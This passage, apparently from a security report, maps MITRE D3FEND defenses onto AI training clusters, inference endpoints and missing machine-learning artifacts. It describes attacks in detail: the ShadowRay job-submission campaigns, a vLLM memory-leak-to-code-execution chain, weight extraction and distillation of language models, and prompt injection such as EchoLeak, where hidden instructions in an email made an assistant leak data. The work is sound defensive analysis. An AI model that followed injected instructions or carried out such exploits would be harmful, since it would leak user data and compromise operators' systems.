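| Scheduled Job Analysis | Checks timed jobs on an operating system | Beside the point |
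| System Daemon Monitoring | Watches system services, which the job may not touch | Beside the point |
| Executable Denylisting | Blocks known bad programs; an attacker can build a new one | Beside the point |
| Process Self-Modification Detection | Looks for programs that rewrite their own code | Beside the point |
| Application-based Process Isolation | Separates parts of one program | Beside the point |

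Eight of the 16 are useful, whereas the entries for GPU nodes are empty. But all eight act on a job after the scheduler has accepted it, and none limits which data the job may read. An intruder's job might not trigger any of them if it runs under an account that has permission and opens a checkpoint with ordinary Python code.

To terminate an attacker's job, an engineer has to delete the CronJob or other object that creates the containers, then remove any that are still running. MITRE notes that attackers can configure container deployments to keep a set number of containers running. If a security tool only kills the process on one node, Kubernetes will start a replacement, perhaps on another node.

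D3FEND's definition of a Scheduled Job could also lead someone to stop the wrong process, because it describes the process that executes scheduled tasks, which is really the scheduler. Stopping the scheduler on a Kubernetes cluster would prevent new pods from being assigned to a node, but a malicious pod that was already running would continue.

**Rebooting a node** is expensive because most large training runs keep all their GPUs in step. If one node disappears, the others can't continue, and the job has to go back to its last checkpoint. For a job on $G$ GPUs that saves a checkpoint every $c$ hours and takes $s$ hours to restart, a reboot at a random moment costs on average

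$$G\left(\frac{c}{2}+s\right)$$

Rebooting a compromised node during a training run on 1,024 GPUs, with hourly checkpoints and a 15-minute restart, loses 768 GPU-hours on average, or about $2,300 to $3,100 at $3 to $4 per GPU-hour. That is a small price for removing an intruder from a node that holds valuable weights. Waiting for the next checkpoint would cut the loss by two thirds but give the intruder up to another hour. A reboot may not remove the intruder, since malware can set itself to run at startup.

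**Scheduled Job Analysis** is the only defense that D3FEND links to Job Schedule. MITRE's undated entry, *Scheduled Job Analysis*, describes comparing a job's files and the servers it contacts with a list of known malware, an approved list or a reputation service. Its examples are two Windows tools, "at" and "schtasks". The idea would transfer well to a cluster, where a tool could check each job's container image and download addresses before the job starts. A product that inspects Windows tasks won't make these checks, so a developer who buys one because of the D3FEND link may get no protection for the cluster.

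### Controls on who can run what

Cluster engineers mostly try to keep malicious jobs from starting or limit what a job can reach. D3FEND covers some of their usual controls under other names.

| Control | Closest D3FEND technique | Match | Among the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based permissions | User Account Permissions | Good | No |
| Admission policy | Container Image Analysis, Executable Allowlisting | Partial | Only Executable Allowlisting |
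| Signed images | Executable Allowlisting | Fair | Yes |
| Separate namespaces | User Account Permissions with traffic filtering | Indirect | No |
| Network policy | Inbound and Outbound Traffic Filtering | Good | No |

**Role-based permissions** specify which users and programs can perform which actions. ATT&CK's main advice for T1053.007 is to let only authorised administrators create container orchestration jobs. That works on a cluster that runs a company's website, but not on one where researchers submit jobs all day. A better rule for training is to let researchers submit ordinary jobs in their team's namespace and to reserve CronJobs and privileged containers for administrators. The service account that can read the most valuable weights should be in a different namespace, where few people can create pods.

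The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also maps T1053.007 to privileged account management. Its older mapping, based on ATT&CK version 9, links Deploy Container to several NIST controls, including least privilege and boundary protection. Developers can use these links where D3FEND's entry is empty.

**An admission policy** is a set of rules that Kubernetes applies to each request before it creates anything. For a training cluster, a basic policy could reject a pod if it:

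- uses an image from outside the company's registry, or one without a valid signature
- asks for privileged mode or for access to the host's processes or network
- mounts a folder from the host that isn't on an approved list
- uses a service account that belongs to another project

These checks resemble the warning signs in MITRE's *Behavior-chain detection for T1610 Deploy Container* (2025), which are unapproved images, risky settings and containers started by non-administrators. A policy can reject such containers before they are created, while a detector raises an alarm afterwards. The last sign would be useless on a training cluster, where non-administrators start nearly every job.

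MITRE's November 2026 D3FEND list has no class for an admission policy. Container Image Analysis covers the contents of the image, but an attacker can ask Kubernetes to run a safe image in privileged mode. Someone who relied on D3FEND's names could miss this risk.

**Image signatures** prove where an image came from, as model signatures do for weights. However, researchers often use one approved image for months and load their latest code from a shared folder when the job starts, so the signature covers Python and its libraries but not the training script. The job can instead fetch an exact version of the script from a code repository after a second person has reviewed it. This would slow small experiments, so it makes most sense for jobs that can read the most valuable weights.

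The term **namespace** also has two meanings. Linux kernel namespaces give each container a separate view of processes and files, and are part of Kernel-based Process Isolation. A Kubernetes namespace mainly groups objects so that administrators can assign permissions and quotas. By default, pods in different Kubernetes namespaces can connect to each other and share a node.

Network policies limit which pods can exchange traffic, if the cluster's networking software enforces them. A training job's pods need to reach each other, the checkpoint store and perhaps a package server. If the policy blocks everything else, a malicious job can't easily send out what it has read.

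A security team could also watch for unusual jobs, as MITRE suggests for T1053.007. One of MITRE's analytics flags containers whose names have not appeared in the past 30 days. Training systems often give each job a new name, so this would flag most of the day's jobs. Another flags new files in the folder from which a Kubernetes node starts pods without a request to the API server. Researchers have no reason to write there, so this analytic should produce far fewer alerts.

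### The ShadowRay campaigns

Attackers have taken over many AI clusters by submitting jobs. In late 2023, security researchers reported that Ray's Jobs API, which users call to submit work, did not check who was calling it, so anyone who could reach its network port could run code on the cluster. The flaw is CVE-2023-48022, and the attacks that exploit it are known as ShadowRay.

Oligo, an Israeli security company, disclosed the first campaign on 26 March 2024, according to R Street's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. Oligo's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* dates the earliest activity to 5 September 2023. The company reported thousands of compromised servers across hundreds of clusters and estimated the value of the affected machines and computing power at almost $1 billion. That estimate is best read as an upper bound, because Oligo sells protection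 against such attacks and included hardware that attackers "might" have compromised.

Most attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but Oligo found that the servers also exposed database passwords, cloud account keys, and Hugging Face tokens that would have let an attacker replace a company's published models. In one case, the software that manages Ray on Kubernetes had administrator permissions for the Kubernetes API, so a break-in through Ray could have spread to the rest of the Kubernetes cluster.

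#### The return in 2025

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported on 18 November 2025 that a different group was using the same flaw and may have been doing so since September 2024. More than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. The larger figure counts all exposed servers, whether or not they were compromised, and includes some decoys set up to attract attackers.

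The attack mostly used Ray's normal features.

1. The attackers sent small test jobs to Ray servers across the internet. A server that ran the job contacted an address they were watching, which told them that it was open.
2. They submitted a larger job that listed the cluster's nodes and used Ray's scheduler to run their code on each one.
3. The code measured the available processors and claimed about 60 percent of them for mining, which left enough for the owner's jobs to keep running.
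4. It also installed a cron job that downloaded and ran the attackers' latest script every 15 minutes.

One compromised cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another system, the attackers could reach a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found model weights on some machines and warned that attackers could steal them. They confirmed the theft of database credentials but showed only that attackers had access to the weights, not that they copied them.

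Ray's monitoring missed some of the mining. On one machine, the dashboard showed 0 percent GPU use while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied. A team that compares GPU activity with the list of scheduled jobs should therefore measure that activity through the GPU driver rather than the scheduler.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, and they had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened another account within two hours. Removing the attackers' download sites did little to stop them because the Ray servers were still exposed.

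### The dispute over the flaw

Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray is meant to run code on request and that the missing login check was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". Anyscale expected users to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. It worried that a built-in login would give users false confidence, but promised to add one later as an extra layer of protection.

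After Oligo's first report, TechTarget wrote that Anyscale had received no reports of exploitation. Anyscale then published *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, which acknowledged Oligo's evidence of attacks on "misconfigured" clusters and offered a tool to check for open ports. Anyscale cautioned that a clean result doesn't prove that a cluster is closed, because a firewall may forward traffic from a port that the tool doesn't test.

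Anyscale was right that a login check can't make it safe to run untrusted code. But it expected users to isolate their clusters, which turned out badly, partly because of Ray's own documentation. Oligo found that the official Kubernetes guide encouraged users to expose the dashboard on all network interfaces. The dispute also made the problem harder to notice, since many scanners skip disputed flaws and there was no fixed version to install.

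The maintainers have since changed course.

| Date or version | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025, Ray 2.52 | Adds optional token authentication, in which each request must include a shared secret |
| December 2025 | The CVE program withdraws a second report, about the insecure default in 2.52 |
| Ray 2.59 | Turns tokens on by default for local clusters |
| Ray 2.61 | Extends the default to all clusters, according to documentation from November 2026 |

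Saglam's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025) announced the tokens three days after Oligo's second report. *CVE-2025-34351*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that the second report was withdrawn on the grounds that the default was consistent with the vendor's security model. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still marked the original flaw as disputed after a revision in December 2025.

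A token would have stopped the attackers who found an open port, but it does much less against an intruder already inside the company. Ray's documentation describes one token for the whole cluster, which never expires and which Ray stores unencrypted by default. Anyone who copies it has the same access as every other user. Companies that run Ray on Kubernetes can instead tie access to Kubernetes role-based permissions, which lets them remove one person's access without changing everyone's token. Ray's maintainers still recommend network isolation and separate clusters for jobs that shouldn't be able to affect each other.

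### What D3FEND would have suggested against ShadowRay

A developer who looked up the campaign in ATT&CK would not have reached the 16 defenses. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) lists ten techniques for the first campaign, including attacks on public-facing applications (T1190) and theft of computing power (T1496.001), but not T1053.007. MITRE's *ShadowRay (C0045)*, the version for ATT&CK v19, lists the same ten. The omission is reasonable, since the attackers submitted jobs to Ray rather than to a container orchestrator. But without T1053.007, the list covers the break-in and its results and includes no technique for misuse of the scheduler.

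Starting from the software weakness doesn't work well either. NVD classifies the flaw behind ShadowRay as CWE-918, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests for them. The actual weakness is missing authentication, CWE-306, so a D3FEND user who started from NVD's classification would get advice about a different problem.

If the developer had found T1053.007 anyway, the 16 defenses would have helped with the later steps of the 2025 attack.

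| Step | Help from the 16 | Better control |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Ray server from the internet | None | Filter inbound traffic |
| Submit a job without logging in | None | Require a token or Kubernetes login |
| Run code on every node through Ray | None | Use separate Ray clusters |
| Start a miner | Executable Allowlisting, Process Spawn Analysis, Process Lineage Analysis | Also filter outbound traffic |
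| Reinstall the malware with cron | Scheduled Job Analysis | Rebuild the node from a clean image |
| Read passwords from running jobs | None | Use short-lived credentials with few permissions |

Executable Allowlisting would need to check a program's hash or signature, because the attackers gave their miner names that looked like Python or a system service. Scheduled Job Analysis was irrelevant to the submitted job but applies directly to the cron job. It might still have missed the cron job, because the script came from GitLab and later GitHub, which a reputation service would probably trust, and only 28 of 65 antivirus products recognised the miner the group used in its second phase.

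## Inference endpoints

An inference endpoint is deliberately open to requests, unlike the Ray servers in the ShadowRay attacks, which were exposed to the internet by mistake. On a public service, anyone can get an account and send requests. Some attackers use this access to exploit a flaw in the serving software, the program that loads the model and answers requests. Others send many valid requests and train a copy of the model on the answers.

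D3FEND returns several defenses against the software attack. It returns none for the copying, and adding a class for the endpoint wouldn't help much.

### A flaw in vLLM

vLLM is an open-source program that many companies use to serve language models. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a flaw in versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, which affects servers that accept images and video. The attack goes like this:

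1. The attacker sends an invalid image. The image library reports an error, and vLLM passes the error message back to the attacker, including an address in the server's memory.
2. The attacker uses the address to work out where the program's parts are in memory. Operating systems randomise these locations to prevent exactly this, but the leak cuts the possibilities from about 4 billion to about eight.
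3. The attacker submits a video with a malformed JPEG 2000 image in it. The decoder writes past the end of the memory reserved for the picture, which lets the attacker run code on the server.

Four billion is about $2^{32}$ and eight is $2^3$, so the error message reveals 29 of the 32 unknown bits. A wrong guess would probably crash the server. If the server restarts with new random locations, the attacker can request another leak and guess again, succeeding after eight attempts on average. Several crashes in a row, each soon after an image error, should therefore trigger an alert.

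Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw as critical and traces the third step to a separate bug in the decoder, CVE-2025-9951. Red Hat offers no workaround it considers adequate, so its customers have to update. An operator whose model handles only text can also reject images and video before they reach vLLM.

### The endpoint in D3FEND's web classes

MITRE's class list of 17 November 2026 has a reasonable class for each part of an endpoint except the model and the prompt.

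| Part of the endpoint | D3FEND class | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The address to which programs send requests | Web API Resource | Good |
| vLLM | Web Application Server | Fair; it also runs the model |
| The server in front, which decrypts requests and checks keys | Reverse Proxy Server | Good |
| A filter that inspects requests | Web Application Firewall | Good |
| The requests in transit | Inbound Internet Web Traffic | Good |

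The matching attack is ATT&CK's T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application. MITRE's D3FEND entry of the same name had a relationship graph as of 2 December 2026. In the March 2023 ontology, MITRE recorded that the attack *injects* a Database Query, *modifies* a Process Segment (a region of a running program's memory) and *produces* Inbound Internet Network Traffic. None of these is a class in the table above.

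The traffic class is the closest match, but it is broader than the one in the table. As of 8 September 2026, MITRE's *Inbound Internet Web Traffic* page lists no related offensive techniques. D3FEND's main rule passes defenses only down the hierarchy, so a defense recorded only against web traffic would not appear for T1190, even though attacks on web servers are the most familiar form of that technique.

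The links for the traffic defenses below come from SPARTA's copies of D3FEND. SPARTA's *Inbound Internet Network Traffic* lists two techniques, and its *Inbound Network Traffic* adds filtering. The last three rows follow from what those techniques do, so a developer should check them in MITRE's current mappings file.

| Defense | Artifact | Effect on the vLLM attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound Traffic Filtering | Inbound Network Traffic | Strong for a private server; a public one has to accept strangers |
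| Network Traffic Analysis | Inbound Internet Network Traffic | Can recognise a known exploit if it sees decrypted requests |
| Inbound Session Volume Analysis | Inbound Internet Network Traffic | None; the attack needs only a few requests |
| Process Segment Execution Prevention | Process Segment | Makes the attack harder, but attackers can reuse code already in memory |
| Segment Address Offset Randomization | Process Segment | Little; this is the protection that the leak defeats |
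| Database Query String Analysis | Database Query | None; the attack doesn't involve a database |

The current site supports the traffic links at the family level. MITRE's *Network Traffic Filtering* (as of 18 November 2026) and *Network Traffic Analysis* (as of 2 December) both list T1190 among the related attacks.

MITRE's *Inbound Traffic Filtering* describes blocking traffic by port, service and address range. This would keep outsiders away from a vLLM server that only the company's own programs use, but it would not protect a public chatbot, where an attacker's requests arrive at the same port as everyone else's. The malicious video may not arrive as inbound traffic, because vLLM can accept a web address in place of a file and download the video itself. Outbound Traffic Filtering on the serving node would block that download and make it harder for an intruder to send out the model's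 weights.

An update fixes the flaw. ATT&CK lists Update Software as a mitigation for T1190, and MITRE's manual mapping connects it to D3FEND's Software Update. The mapping also connects Exploit Protection to Application Hardening and Shadow Stack Comparisons, which make memory errors harder to exploit.

A developer who starts from ATLAS, the AI catalogue, would miss all of this because the D3FEND entry for AML.T0049, MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, listed no artifacts as of 24 August 2026. The ATT&CK technique of the same name, MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), includes containers among its platforms, so it fits a typical vLLM deployment well enough.

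### Copying a model through its answers

The second attacker uses model extraction, which means reconstructing a model, or part of one, from its answers to queries. This doesn't require a flaw. Tramèr and colleagues did it to commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Their easiest target was logistic regression, which has one weight for each of its $d$ inputs plus a constant. Each answer that includes a probability gives one linear equation in these $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitable queries reveal the whole model.

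Language models have far too many weights for this, but some interfaces have leaked a part. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies an internal vector $g$ of $h$ numbers by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wg$$

The vocabulary is much larger than $h$, so the score vectors $z$ from many queries lie in a space of only $h$ dimensions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this to find $h$ for two small OpenAI models and recover the last layer's weights $W$, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. They recovered only that layer, which can't work as a chatbot without the rest of the model. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that had exposed the scores.

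#### Distillation

Distillation leaves the original weights alone and trains a second model, the student, to imitate a teacher's answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised it in 2015 as a way to compress models, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. If $x$ is a question and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

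$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training a student model on a teacher model's answers raises the probability that the student assigns to each token the teacher generated. The attacker needs only the text of the answers, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent the attack.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* (2025) that a small set of one model's outputs can be enough to train another. They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They kept 1,000 difficult and varied examples and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on those. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, which would cost $21 to $28 at $3 to $4 per GPU-hour, excluding the cost of querying Gemini.

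| Model | Correct answers out of 30 (AIME 2024, a mathematics competition) |
|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8 |
| Student after training | 15 |
| Student, made to reason for longer | 17 |
| Gemini, the teacher | 18 |

The test had only thirty questions, and the problems were similar to the training data. Qwen was also already a capable model, so the examples may have taught it to use knowledge it had rather than adding much new knowledge. A thousand answers can be enough to copy a valuable skill, though not everything a frontier model can do, and no operator would find a thousand requests unusual.

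#### The campaigns of 2026

Commercial campaigns are much larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
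| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from the same month, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Both companies compete with the developers who would benefit from distillation, and they published summaries of their evidence rather than the logs. Their numbers are still the best public guide to the scale of distillation attempts.

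On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

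The Chinese reply is correct about the technique, which is common and not in itself illegal. But it doesn't address the complaints about fraudulent accounts or about OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, which restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. The same request can be permitted or forbidden depending on who sends it and what they later do with the answer, and a defender can't see either from the request.

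### Why a class for the endpoint wouldn't help

ATLAS lists *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* as AML.T0024. As of 23 August 2026, the D3FEND entry for this attack listed no artifacts, so a query for defenses against it returned none.

As with T1530, the theft of data from cloud storage, the obvious fix looks like recording the missing link. An editor could create a subclass of Web API Resource, perhaps called Inference API, and record that AML.T0024 *accesses* it. The subclass would inherit every defense recorded against Web API Resource and its parents.

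It is unclear how many defenses D3FEND links to a web resource. MITRE's undated entry *Web Resource* states that the class has no direct neighbors, but the same line has appeared on classes that do have links. Defenses for a web resource mostly control who can reach it. They would stop someone with no key and might catch someone with a stolen one, but a distiller who has opened an account, paid the bill and sent well-formed requests passes all of those checks.

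The harm comes from what the requests contain and how many there are. A student doing homework and a distillation script can send the same message, such as "Solve this integral step by step." The requests that one attacker sends through all their accounts can be individually harmless but together worth millions of dollars.

Distillation doesn't fit naturally into D3FEND's descriptions. A link to *some* member of a class works for malware, because one malicious file is enough to cause harm. Distillation involves a large collection of ordinary messages that have only the person behind them in common.

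AML.T0024 also combines attacks that need different defenses. MITRE's definition includes leaks of private training data. If a model repeats someone's phone number, a single response is enough to cause harm, and an output filter could catch it. Recording artifacts separately for each narrower technique would work better than using one link for all of them.

### User behavior, sessions and accounts

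Three existing groups of classes come closer to the idea of a collection of requests.

| Class | Fit for distillation | Links in D3FEND |
|---|---|---|
| User Behavior | Best by definition, but for one user at a time | None (September 2026) |
| Session | Poor; a program can start a new session for each request | Varies by type of session |
| User Account | Poor for finding the attack, good for stopping it | Valid Accounts, Create Account, Account Manipulation (April 2026) |

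Even if someone linked AML.T0024 to the **User Behavior** class, the query would return nothing, because the class's entry had no related defensive or offensive techniques as of 3 September 2026. The class otherwise sounds ideal, since MITRE's *User Behavior* defines it as a pattern of user actions.

D3FEND has a family of techniques for analyzing behavior. As of 8 April 2026, MITRE's *User Behavior Analysis* lists 12, including the parent. User Data Transfer Analysis, which examines how much data a user transfers, could count the tokens each customer receives. Resource Access Pattern Analysis could examine which models each customer uses. The class and the family need to be connected before a query can get from one to the other.

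These techniques usually compare a user's current activity with their past activity. MITRE's *Resource Access Pattern Analysis* (undated) cites a patent that gives 90 days as an example of the time needed to learn what is normal. A fraudulent account may be only a week old, and if it has been used for distillation since the first day, distillation is its normal behavior. MITRE also warns that an attacker who moves "low and slow" may not trigger an alert.

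Session defenses are designed for people using browsers. MITRE's *Web Session Activity Analysis* (undated) examines clicks, the time between them and the order of page views. It would help on a chatbot's website, where a script that never pauses to read is conspicuous, but API requests have no clicks. MITRE's *Web Session Access Mediation* (undated) protects sessions against hijacking, but a distiller uses their own session, so this wouldn't stop them.

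The **User Account** class leads to the most useful response. In data from 16 April 2026, MITRE links it to Create Account. In ATT&CK, that technique describes an intruder adding an account to the victim's own systems, so it only loosely matches the opening of 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The defenses fit better. Agent Authentication *strengthens* a User Account, and checking customers' identities makes fraudulent accounts more expensive. Account Locking lets the operator close fraudulent accounts once it has identified them.

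MITRE's mitigation mapping also leads to the behavior family, because it connects Behavior Prevention on Endpoint to eight of these techniques. The name is misleading for an AI developer, because "endpoint" here means a computer such as a laptop or server.

### Rate limits and detection across accounts

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a given time. None of the techniques in D3FEND's families for user behavior and network traffic is a rate limit. The closest, MITRE's *Inbound Session Volume Analysis* (undated), resembles one only superficially. It counts the packets that flood a network in a denial-of-service attack, including the SYN packets that open connections, and raises an alert when the count passes a threshold. One connection can carry thousands of API requests, so the packet count is little help in detecting distillation. The technique also only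 raises an alert, whereas a rate limit refuses requests over the cap.

Even a proper rate limit has a weakness. If an attacker needs $N$ exchanges and has $A$ accounts with a limit of $L$ exchanges a day each, the collection takes

$$t = \frac{N}{AL}$$

days. The table assumes a strict limit of 100 a day, which would already annoy programmers whose coding tools send hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

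| Exchanges needed | 1 account | 20 accounts | 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the training set in *s1*) | 10 days | Half a day | Under a day |
| 59,000 (all the questions in *s1*) | 590 days | 30 days | Under a day |
| 16 million (Anthropic's total) | 438 years | 22 years | 6.7 days |

Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. Over three months, that would be about seven a day, fewer than many honest customers send. Rate limits are still worth having because they force a large campaign to use many accounts, and acquiring those accounts leaves traces.

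Most data leaves an inference endpoint through legitimate use, so a running total of all outgoing data, which works for a checkpoint store, doesn't help. The defender has to work out which accounts are linked before totaling the data sent to them.

1. Collect signals that accounts may share an owner, such as payment details, network addresses, creation dates and similar wording in their prompts.
2. Group the accounts that share several signals.
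3. Measure the whole group's volume and the range of its questions. A real team of programmers asks about its own code, while a distiller may work through a whole syllabus.
4. Limit or close the group together, so that the attacker can't simply move traffic to the accounts that remain.

Anthropic found shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. Attackers can avoid some of these signals by buying access from resellers. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with traffic from unrelated customers.

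False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be honest. A university that pays for all its students' accounts with one card would look especially suspicious. It makes sense to ask a flagged group for proof of identity first, and to close accounts only when several signals indicate fraud.

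D3FEND includes parts of this method. Job Function Access Pattern Analysis compares users with others in the same role, which requires knowing each user's job. Network Traffic Community Deviation groups machines inside a network into communities and looks for unusual communication between those communities. Neither technique looks for one owner behind many customer accounts.

Operators can also make each answer less useful for training. Some show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which would have withheld the main training material used in *s1*. But summaries make it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer, and the final answers are still good training data.

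### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed and fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker make it leak a user's data by sending one email. As with distillation, the message was valid at the network and mail-server level, and the harm came from its content.

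D3FEND can describe SQL injection, an older attack of this kind in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, through the 2023 link from T1190 to Database Query. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one sequence of tokens, and training it to tell them apart works only some of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defense got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

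Prompt injection would be easier than distillation to add to D3FEND, because a single message can be the harmful object. A class for prompts could connect the attack to filters that inspect each prompt. Until such filters are more reliable, an operator gets more protection from limiting what the model can do after reading something malicious. For example, an assistant that summarises email doesn't need to send data to arbitrary web addresses, and D3FEND already covers blocking that traffic as Outbound Traffic Filtering.

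## Missing machine-learning artifacts and how to add them

D3FEND has no classes for prompts, model weights, training data or model outputs. MITRE has imported ATLAS's attacks on these objects but doesn't seem to have linked any of them to artifacts. MITRE has already extended D3FEND to factories and spacecraft, which are good precedents for filling the gap. An extension for AI could start with seven new classes, but half of the empty ATLAS entries in a sample of 18 could use classes that D3FEND already has.

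### What the artifact list leaves out

As of 17 November 2026, D3FEND has hundreds of digital artifact classes, including separate classes for bitmap and vector images and for more than 30 Windows system calls. But no class describes a model, its weights, a checkpoint, a training dataset, a prompt, a training run or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image).

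| Machine-learning object | Closest existing class | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model, weights or checkpoint | File, Binary Large Object | Also covers spreadsheets and holiday photos |
| Training dataset | File, Database | Same |
| Prompt | Digital Text, Digital Message | Also covers text that no model reads |
| Embedding | Database Record | Fits only embeddings stored in a database |
| Training run | Process | One run has processes on many nodes |

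The list may be slightly out of date, because it still includes the class Telecommand, which version 1.6.0 of the ontology (31 August 2026) replaced with Wireless Command. However, MITRE doesn't mention any machine-learning classes in its notes for 1.6.0, so the gap probably remains.

D3FEND's scope already allows for the missing machine-learning artifacts. MITRE defines a digital artifact as an information-bearing object that is, or is encoded to be used with, a digital computer system, which clearly includes weights and prompts. The definition also allows "an implicit summarization of changes to or properties of other artifacts", which is broad enough to include everything a customer has asked a model, the object that matters in distillation.

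Searching D3FEND's site for machine-learning terms can be misleading. MITRE's index of June 2026 has pages for GPT, BERT, transformer-based learning and many other methods, but these belong to a separate taxonomy of defenders' analytic methods, added in October 2023. A vendor could use this taxonomy to specify, for example, that its malware detector relies on a convolutional neural network. The GPT entry describes a way of analysing data, so it doesn't help a developer protect a GPT model from theft.

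### ATLAS techniques without artifacts

MITRE added ATLAS to the D3FEND ontology in version 1.3.0 (December 2025) and updated it to the June 2026 edition in version 1.5.0 (July 2026). A new version of the website, released the same day as the update, made ATLAS available in D3FEND's search, matrices and inference tools. MITRE has since released a newer edition of ATLAS, 2026.07 (*ATLAS*, 2026).

A script imports the names, numbers and definitions of the ATLAS techniques. A person then has to decide which artifacts each technique touches. MITRE imported three other attack catalogues in the same release, and its notes show which catalogues have had their techniques matched to artifacts.

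| Catalogue added in December 2025 | Subject | Releases that list new artifact links |
|---|---|---|
| SPARTA | Spacecraft | 1.4.0, 1.5.0, 1.6.0 |
| ATT&CK for ICS | Industrial control systems | 1.5.0 |
| ATT&CK Mobile | Phones and tablets | None |
| ATLAS | AI systems | None |

Subjects other than AI are therefore neglected too. Version 1.4.0 also updated the ontology's build software to process artifact links on ATLAS techniques, which suggests that MITRE expects to add such links.

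In a sample of 18 ATLAS entries on D3FEND's site, including the four from earlier sections, all 18 have the notice that no artifacts are defined. Five of the entries date from late August 2026, and the rest are undated. If the sample were random, the share $p$ of ATLAS techniques that do have artifacts could be at most the value that satisfies

$$(1-p)^{18} = 0.05$$

at 95 percent confidence, or about 15 percent. The sample isn't random, so this is only a rough guide. An exact count should use the ontology file. The mappings file that MITRE publishes contains only completed links between attacks and defenses, so it would leave out an attack that had an artifact but no matching defense.

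#### Entries that need only a link

Nine of the 18 techniques could use existing classes. The choices in the right-hand column are suggestions.

| ATLAS technique | Existing class |
|---|---|
| AI Artifacts (AML.T0112.001), Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) | Deserialization Function |
| Machine Compromise (AML.T0112) | Application Process |
| Escape to Host (AML.T0105) | Container Runtime |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) | Inbound Internet Network Traffic |
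| Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) | Database, Service Account |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | File, Delete File |
| AI Service API (AML.T0096) | Outbound Internet Encrypted Web Traffic |
| Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) | Shell Command |

Many of these are familiar attacks in which AI is only the means. MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes an attacker who gets an AI agent to delete files. Backups help as much here as they would if the attacker had typed the command. In MITRE's *AI Service API*, an intruder hides commands to a compromised machine in the normal traffic of an AI service, so defenders would look for them in the network traffic. MITRE's *Generate Malicious Commands* gives the example of LAMEHUG, malware from the Russian group APT28 that got its commands from a model hosted on Hugging Face. A GPU node that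 can't reach outside model services couldn't fetch such commands.

MITRE's *Data from AI Services* covers attackers who use a company's chat agent to read data they couldn't reach directly. The agent may have access to more databases than the person querying it. This is mainly a problem with the agent's permissions, and D3FEND already has a class for the account the agent uses.

#### Entries that should stay empty

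Three more of the 18 probably don't need artifacts. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attacks* covers developing an attack, and *Software Tools* covers obtaining tools for one. Both usually happen on the attacker's own computers, where the victim has nothing to defend. *AI Intellectual Property Theft* describes the economic harm after an attacker has stolen or copied a model. It makes more sense to record artifacts for the theft and the copying separately, since they need different defenses.

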